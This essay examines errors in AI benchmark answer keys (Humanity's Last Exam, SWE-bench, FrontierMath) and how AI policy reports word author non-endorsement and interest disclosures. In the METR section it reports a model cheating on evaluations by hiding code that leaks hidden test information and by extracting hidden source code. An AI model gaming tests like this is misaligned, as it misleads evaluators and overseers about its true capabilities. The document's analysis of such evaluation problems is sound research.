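In its main objections to Anthropic's reports, METR questioned whether the evidence supported a broad conclusion. A benchmark depends on a narrower claim, that its scoring accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Experts can test that claim question by question. Someone who works through a question can find that its official answer is wrong, which a comment on a general text such as NIST AI 800-2 can't reveal.

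A benchmark that rejects right answers can make a dangerous model look harmless, while one that accepts wrong answers can make a weak model look capable and may lead its developer to add unnecessary safeguards. If auditors examine only the questions that models fail, the scoring errors they find will mostly be right answers marked wrong.

### The error hunt for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. Its organisers are the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

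*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a screening process in which a question reached human reviewers only if leading AI models failed it. This kept out easy questions, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that solved one correctly would appear to have failed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If 5 per cent of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer, nearly all of those would get through and make up about 27 per cent of the 13,000. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields and could have caught many of them, but they did not have to check a solution fully if it would take more than five minutes.

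Soon after releasing the questions, the organisers offered rewards to people who found errors. Scale AI's published rules allowed adults to take part unless they worked for the organisers or lived in an excluded country. Only major errors counted, and only the first person to report an error could be rewarded. The organisers alone decided which reports were valid, and the terms set no amounts and guaranteed no payment.

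Entrants had to report errors through a private form, and posting an error publicly disqualified them. This helped keep questions and corrections off web pages that AI companies might use for training. But under the terms, entrants also needed written consent to publish an error, so if the organisers wrongly rejected a report, the critic had no easy way to get a second opinion. The organisers promised a public list of the errors under review and those that qualified for a reward, which is more than NIST promised its commenters.

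The hunt for errors ended on 21 March 2025. According to an update of 3 April in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers removed every error participants had correctly reported. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search, so the drop from 3,000 questions to 2,500 doesn't show how many errors the hunt found.

Models scored about the same on the revised set, but this is weak evidence that the errors were harmless. A model that scores 10 per cent gets 300 of 3,000 questions right. Even if it had got all 500 deleted questions wrong, deleting them would raise its score only to 12 per cent (300/2,500). For a model that scores 80 per cent, the same deletion would raise the score to 96 per cent. Errors that hardly affect scores when a benchmark is new can cause most of the remaining wrong answers once models are good at it.

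### FutureHouse's check and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam without being asked by the organisers. It used its own literature-searching AI agent together with independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent, while the other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the share of incorrect or misleading answers more exactly as 29 per cent, which would be about 93 questions. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its check.

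The organisers replied in a later version of their paper. They had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and let the question writers respond. The experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 per cent when the organisers counted every question to which even one expert objected, a method they considered close to FutureHouse's.

The counting rule can greatly change the estimated error rate. If three reviewers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound question, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent. But a lone objector may also be right. Phan and colleagues mention cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer and others had missed it, and a reviewer could equally know of an old paper that refutes one. The question's author,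 who may have won a prize for it, also has a reason to defend it.

The organisers also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which reviewers can't easily check in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Both are reasonable ways to write a hard question, but these questions don't fit the description in the paper's abstract of every answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

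The organisers sampled 300 questions and estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4 per cent for the whole public set, or about 385 of its 2,500 questions. The sampling error is roughly four percentage points either way. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating in response to criticism.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. Its fix is accepted only if the resulting code passes a set of hidden tests, many written by the programmer who made the original fix.

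Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers examining each one independently. OpenAI published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on this benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

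OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of the problems, or about 82:

- In about 49, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need.
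- In about 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- About 7 had other flaws.

In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but chose another name would fail. In another problem, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all of them, although the description given to the model mentioned only one.

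The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of the full set of 500. If the engineers judged correctly, this is the minimum flaw rate, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. If 5 per cent of those were also flawed, the total would be about 100, or 20 per cent.

The 59.4 per cent can't be applied to the whole set to conclude that 297 problems were flawed, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. An unfair test is one reason a model fails, so the sample probably contains a higher share of flawed problems than the whole set. The sample also can't show how often the tests accept bad solutions, since many of the problems where this happens would be among those that o3 consistently passed.

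### What the floor implies about high scores

OpenAI called the 82 flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible". If all of them were impossible, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent, and the best score at the time, 80.9 per cent, would be close to that limit. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option that was not in the problem description but was in a later version of the software. Its training data probably included that version, or notes about it.

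OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and might have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another AI judge to check the strongest cases for leaks.

Scores are hard to compare when models can pass problems from memory. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 problems, or 80 per cent. Model A solves 400 of the 418 problems without known flaws (96 per cent) and none of the flawed ones. Model B passes 31 flawed problems from memory and solves only 369 of the others (88 per cent). Model A is better at programming, but both get the same score. A model that scores above 83.6 per cent must have passed at least one flawed problem, though it could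 have done so by guessing a function's name rather than remembering it. A model with a lower score may still have passed some problems from memory, as Model B did.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type in which it had found less contamination. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

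In July 2026 OpenAI reported a similar audit of the replacement in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

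This audit selected tasks by filtering the benchmark rather than by starting from one model's failures, so it comes closer to measuring the error rate of the whole benchmark. It could also find tests that were too easy to pass. But the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If they had checked a random 50 of those and found five broken, that would suggest about 45 broken tasks among the 445.

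The score is also hard to reconcile with the error rate if "broken" means impossible. A pass rate of 80.3 per cent is 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones, so the best model must have passed at least 105 tasks the engineers thought were broken. Some of these had tests that let incomplete solutions through, but that was the engineers' main complaint for only about 69 tasks. At least 36 passes were therefore on tasks with a different main complaint, usually a fault that should have made passing harder. The model may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the solutions, or the engineers may have been too severe.

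OpenAI's advice lasted less than five months. Its February check focused on whether models had memorised SWE-bench Pro, but a benchmark that models haven't memorised can still have bad tests. Both benchmarks take their tasks from fixes that programmers made for other purposes, so it isn't surprising that they share some faults. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

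### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote and checked. The research organisation Epoch AI developed and maintains it, and keeps almost all of the problems private. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. A model submits a short program that produces its answer, and other software compares that answer with the official one.

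In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of FrontierMath problems but assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious. It found other errors while grading new models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and other models had not received credit for correct solutions to two problems because the problems were faulty, so Epoch fixed them and changed the scores.

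In a notice dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a more systematic, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in far more problems, about a third of the total. Epoch believed most of the flags were right but waited for people to review them before publishing corrected scores.

It released the corrected set on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the totals:

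| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch therefore corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42 per cent). The error rate was slightly lower in Tier 4 than in the other tiers, but Epoch removed 14 per cent of Tier 4 problems and less than 2 per cent of the rest, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

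Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is best, but less so for anyone using a fixed score as a danger threshold, because a change to the answer key could push an unchanged model over the threshold.

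Early human reviews found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correcting, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog. A later AI-assisted review led Epoch to correct or remove roughly eight times as many.

Using AI to look for errors can lead to corrections that raise scores more often than they should. If a reviewing model mainly flags problems where it disagrees with the official answer, it will find correct answers that were marked wrong but overlook problems where it makes the same mistake as the human author. People who check the flagged problems can remove false alarms but won't find the errors the model missed, so Epoch would also need people to check some of the problems that the AI had passed.

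### METR's three estimates for one model

An evaluation can also fail when its tasks have correct answers but the model cheats. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

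METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended mostly on how it counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
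|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model makes one attempt at each of ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on six and fails one. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 90 per cent if it counts as success, and 75 per cent (three of four) if the evaluator leaves out the six tasks. None of these figures shows what the model would have done on those six tasks if it had been unable to cheat.

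When cheating was rare, METR's usual rule worked well enough because all three methods would have given nearly the same result. With GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that the test already had few long tasks, with only five of its 228 designed to take 16 hours or more.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who saw only that figure could easily have underestimated the model. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, but still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. As in its review of Anthropic's section on automated research,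 METR based its reassurance mostly on evidence from outside the test.

Fixing the bugs and rerunning the affected tasks would be better than arguing about which rule is fairest. METR thinks its prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, so it could run the same tasks with clearer prohibitions and see whether the three estimates move closer together.

### What the auditors stood to gain

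A developer that audits a benchmark on which it competes has a reason to look for errors that cost it points. OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Verified problems to audit based on the failures of its own model, o3, so it would have missed a faulty problem that o3 passed and a rival's model failed. But OpenAI was also criticizing a benchmark it had created, and it began its account of contamination with its own models. It was also embarrassing for OpenAI to withdraw its advice about SWE-bench Pro. Readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's motives, because the disputed problems come from public software and anyone can check whether a test requires a function name that the description leaves out.

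Epoch knows FrontierMath better than outsiders do and can correct it, but every error it announces damages the benchmark's reputation. Its announcement that 42 per cent of the problems had errors is good evidence that this risk did not stop it from disclosing them. However, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and any developer would welcome higher scores. The corrections left the rankings broadly unchanged, which suggests that they did not especially favour OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't check most of the corrections because only 12 problems are public. Epoch could let an independent mathematician examine a random sample of the corrections and publish the result.

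FutureHouse had the least to gain from models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, but it had an interest in finding errors, because it used its own AI agent and a long list would advertise the agent. The organisers had an interest in defending their benchmark. Each side reported the figure that suited it better, but the organisers' recount raised their figure from 18 to 25 per cent, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about method.

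The two teams could settle more of their disagreement by agreeing on a counting rule and then reviewing the same random sample of 100 questions. Someone else could secretly add ten questions with answers known to be wrong. If the reviewers caught only eight, they would probably also be missing about a fifth of the real errors, or more if those were harder to spot.

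## What a named author or reviewer vouches for

Anyone with the right expertise can check a benchmark's answer key without knowing who wrote it. Advice about what governments or companies should do is harder to check, so readers often look at the names on the document instead. Many AI safety documents include a non-endorsement statement to limit what readers infer from those names, but the wording varies considerably.

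### A paper with 48 authors

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine confidential evidence from the leading AI companies and verify those companies' claims about safety and security. The 48 authors come from more than two dozen organisations, including GovAI, METR, several universities and a few companies. Their eight recommendations range from clearer rules on insurance to a government-backed body that would oversee the auditors.

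According to a footnote on the title page, every author contributed significant writing, research or review to at least one section. For everyone except Miles Brundage, the corresponding author, authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper". An author's name also doesn't imply that their employer endorses the paper.

Brundage is therefore responsible for the whole paper. Each of the other 47 is responsible for having made a significant contribution, which may have been only reviewing one section, and presumably for agreeing to appear on the title page. The footnote doesn't specify who worked on what. Like the statement in the SL5 standard, it also doesn't specify how much anyone disagreed. If a reader finds an error in the recommendation on insurance, Brundage is the only author who has definitely accepted responsibility for it. Two of the authors work for the AI Underwriting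 Company, but they may have contributed to a different section.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for audits. They want one lead auditor to take responsibility for all the work when several organisations share it, because otherwise each may assume that another is accountable. They also cite research on financial auditing in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

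### Four other wordings

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out principles for AI legislation at Governor Gavin Newsom's request. They give affiliations only to identify people, and state that the report does not represent the positions of contributors' institutions. They don't warn that a contributor may disagree with parts of the text. They also name 24 people who reviewed the March 2025 draft, without saying whether those reviewers agreed with it or saw the final version.

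*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists priorities for AI safety research. An eight-person committee wrote a draft, sent it to the participants in an April 2025 conference, and revised it several times in response to their comments. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU's AI Office, who took part as individuals. The title suggests that the contributors agreed, but the text claims only "broad consensus". The account of the process doesn't mention a vote, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone supported a given priority or only a modest majority did.

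In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise research on AI's capabilities and risks. They include a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, the governments that supported it, or even Yoshua Bengio, who chaired it. Bengio nevertheless has "ultimate responsibility" for it. These statements are compatible because a chair can be responsible for summarising the research fairly, including findings he doubts.

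The same report lists 18 companies as reviewers, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its disclaimer covers individuals and governments but not these companies. The other documents name people and include a denial that their employers approved. This report names the companies themselves, without explaining what their review implies.

An older model comes from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The *Acknowledgment of Reviewers*, a standard text for their reports, states that the reviewers "were not asked to endorse the conclusions or recommendations" and did not see the final draft. Responsibility for the report rests entirely with the committee that wrote it and the institution.

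The National Academies' wording is more informative than the others because it describes what happened. Readers learn that nobody asked the reviewers for their agreement and that the text may have changed after the reviewers read it, whereas from "does not necessarily endorse" they learn only not to assume agreement. The Academies' wording also fits the reviewers' job, which under the *Guidelines for the Review of Products* is to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings.

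These lists exist partly because a US law, *Public Law 105-153* (1997), requires the Academy to publish the names of the principal outside reviewers after a report comes out. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, an agency may not use the Academy's advice unless those names and other information are public. A reviewer's name can therefore appear because the law requires it, whatever the reviewer thought of the report. The National Academies used almost identical wording in a letter report with four reviewers, so readers cannot tell from this standard wording whether a particular reviewer approved of the report.

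The table shows what each document tells readers not to assume about the people on its lists.

| Document and people | Agreement with every claim | Employer's approval | Sight of the final text | Responsibility for the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues: authors other than Brundage | Disclaimed | Disclaimed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Brundage and colleagues: people thanked | Disclaimed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
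| Bommasani and colleagues: contributors | Not mentioned | Disclaimed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Bommasani and colleagues: reviewers | Not mentioned | Disclaimed | Not mentioned, but described as reviewers of the draft | Not mentioned |
| Song and colleagues: contributors | Not mentioned | Disclaimed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Bengio and colleagues: writers and advisers | Disclaimed | Disclaimed for governments only | Not mentioned | Given to the chair |
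| National Academies: reviewers | Not asked to endorse | Not mentioned | Disclaimed | Given to the committee and the institution |

Only the Academies directly address whether people saw the final text. The other documents, including the SL5 standard, do not, which is surprising because a late change can reverse a recommendation that a reviewer had liked.

### How California accounted for its comments

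Readers can't learn from any of these statements what happened to a contributor's objections. Bommasani and colleagues went further than most by adding a section on the feedback they received. They had published the draft with a form for expert comments, which drew more than 60 submissions. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

The section summarises the comments without naming the commenters, because the form had promised privacy. It groups the comments into requests for clarification, criticisms of each chapter and topics outside the report's scope, then lists the main changes to each chapter. Readers can sometimes match a criticism to a change. For example, commenters disagreed about whether a law should use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which developers it covers. Some called such thresholds necessary, and others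 wanted the report to reject them more firmly. The final version criticises relying on training computing alone more strongly, which gave the second group at least part of what it wanted.

Other objections are harder to trace through the revision. The draft had drawn lessons from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and some commenters objected that AI companies are more cooperative, since they publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. This complaint doesn't appear in the list of changes. Bommasani and colleagues write that they "maintain different views" on many of the criticisms, but they don't say which ones or why.

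They also attribute the revisions jointly to further review, feedback and the pace of change in AI, so it is unclear whether the new passage on computing came from the public comments, the 24 reviewers or the authors' own second thoughts. Even so, someone whose objection failed can see that the authors understood it, which NIST's commenters usually could not.

### The same people on several lists

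Several reports have long lists of experts, but the lists overlap, so they don't show that hundreds of people independently reached similar views. Bengio is an author of the auditing paper, a reviewer of the California report, a member of the Singapore planning committee and the chair of the international report. Brundage reviewed both the California report and the international one. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair for the EU Code, also reviewed both and is an author of the auditing paper.

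Bengio's name can properly appear on all four documents, since few people know the subject well and someone who reviews all four may improve each of them. But any mistake he makes could affect all four, so his name on the fourth adds less evidence than it did on the first. His role also differs each time. He accepts responsibility for the whole international report, but for the auditing paper he has vouched only for his contribution to one or more sections.

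### Disclosure of interests

A non-endorsement statement shows how far an author agrees with the document. Readers also need a disclosure of interests to know what the author might gain from the document, because an author can sincerely believe in a recommendation and still stand to profit from it.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, held a workshop, and ranked the areas of AI security that most needed work. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, evaluation and auditing services to AI developers, and two of them own part of it. The paper's unusually frank disclosure lists recommendations that match Irregular's services and says that they could "expand the market" for those services. One of these recommendations, writing specifications for top-tier red-teaming,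 ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The design of a vote can influence its result even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose 20 people each choose one priority, and 12 want better information sharing while eight want more auditing. If the organisers list three versions of information sharing and its supporters divide evenly, each version gets four votes and auditing wins with eight. Gekker and colleagues used scores rather than single votes, which should reduce this problem, but the choice and wording of the options can still affect the result.

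RAND, which employed several of the authors, therefore had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured the authors with conflicts of interest and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers read the full disclosure first. Gekker and colleagues write that research shows this makes reviewers scrutinise work more closely, but their disclosure statement cites no study. The practice is still sensible, because reviewers can't look for bias in favour of Irregular unless they know the authors are connected to it.

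The disclosure covers Irregular and Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, but not Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company that employs another author. Perhaps RAND thought this link was too indirect to disclose. Readers can see the employer on the title page but have to work out for themselves whether the company would benefit.

Readers also have to work out possible conflicts of interest from the auditing paper's title page. More demand for audits could bring work or funding to several of the authors' employers, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. The paper also recommends a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and an appendix names METR and Brundage's organisation, AVERI, among the forum's founders. These interests don't make the recommendations wrong, and people who do audits are likely to know what a good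 audit requires.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning a direct stake in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any stake they have. They note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. They think AI may need a higher limit, because there are few leading developers and an auditor with five equally large clients would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. Disclosure would let readers see that an auditor depends on a client, but it would not remove that dependence.

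Readers also have to see the disclosure. The National Academies used to name panel members with conflicts of interest on their website but not in the reports. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 14 of about 5,500 panel members in one year had a conflict the Academies considered relevant. After criticism, a spokesman said the Academies would start naming such people in the reports and in the drafts sent to reviewers.

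### Whether non-endorsement statements do any good

The best reason for a non-endorsement statement is that it lets people criticise a document without committing their employer to what it says. If a name implied approval, a company's lawyers might want to read the whole text before an engineer could point out a mistake. An official at the EU's AI Office would find it hard to join a conference in Singapore if the resulting document might be mistaken for EU policy. The statement also prevents authors from claiming the support of a famous critic who disagreed with them.

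Long documents would have few authors if every author had to agree with every claim. Suppose a paper makes 100 claims, and each of its 48 authors has a 98 per cent chance of agreeing with any given claim, independently of the other claims. The chance that a particular author agrees with all 100 is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so only about six of the 48 could sign without reservation. Real disagreements cluster on a few contentious claims, which would make the number higher, but requiring complete agreement would still exclude many useful contributors.

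However, the statement would read the same if the authors agreed with only 60 per cent of the claims. It also makes it easier for experts to lend their names. If an expert can appear on the title page while disagreeing, the expert has less reason to insist on changes, and the drafters have less reason to make them, than if the expert had to stand behind every recommendation.

Prominent names may also persuade readers despite a disclaimer in a footnote, and authors sometimes encourage this. In his foreword to the international report, Bengio calls it the most rigorous assessment available and immediately mentions contributions from more than 100 experts. The disclaimer that they don't necessarily share its views is on a different page. Both statements are accurate, but a busy minister is more likely to remember the number of experts than the disclaimer.

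To measure how much readers discount the names, researchers could give legislative staff the same page of recommendations in three versions: with no names, with well-known names, and with those names plus a non-endorsement statement in a footnote. They would ask readers how much they trusted the advice and, where names appeared, what share of the named experts probably supported a particular recommendation. If readers guessed 90 per cent without the statement and 88 per cent with it, the statement would have barely changed their estimates. A fourth version could put the statement beside the names.

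### Better records of disagreement

The easiest improvement for a paper like *Frontier AI Auditing* would be to state who contributed to which section. Each author could also mark every recommendation "agree", "disagree" or "no view". With 48 authors and eight recommendations, that is only 384 answers, and the paper could publish the totals without names. Readers would then know whether 45 authors or 25 supported the proposed body to oversee auditors.

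Signed dissents give more detail. Members of a National Academies committee may publish a dissenting opinion, which works well for someone who has a serious objection and is free to express it. An employee of an AI company may not be free to do so, and few people will write a dissent about a badly worded paragraph. A long report can also describe disagreements in its main text. The UK government said that the interim edition of the first international report highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent", which tells readers where experts disagree, though not necessarily which experts hold which view.

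Published reviews, like METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, show what the reviewer objected to. The National Academies instead give authors the comments without the reviewers' names, and ask reviewers not to reveal their comments or how the draft changed, even after publication. Like the Delphi method's anonymity, this is meant to help people speak freely. Removing names before publication would give reviewers only limited protection, because in a small field other experts can often guess who wrote a comment.

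The Academies do have a strong check that the public can't see. According to EPA (2016), the US environmental regulator, a committee must answer its reviewers in a detailed "response to review". The committee need not agree with the reviewers, but one or two independent monitors examine its answers. The California report did almost the reverse, publishing its own writers' summary of the criticism.

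A table of responses could combine the two. Each row would give an objection in neutral words, the authors' decision, the reason for it and the section that changed. An outside monitor would confirm that the table left out nothing important. If each of California's 60 submissions had made ten points, answering all 600 at ten minutes each would have taken 100 hours. That is a lot of work for volunteers, but many of the points would have been duplicates, and the authors had three months between the draft and the final report.
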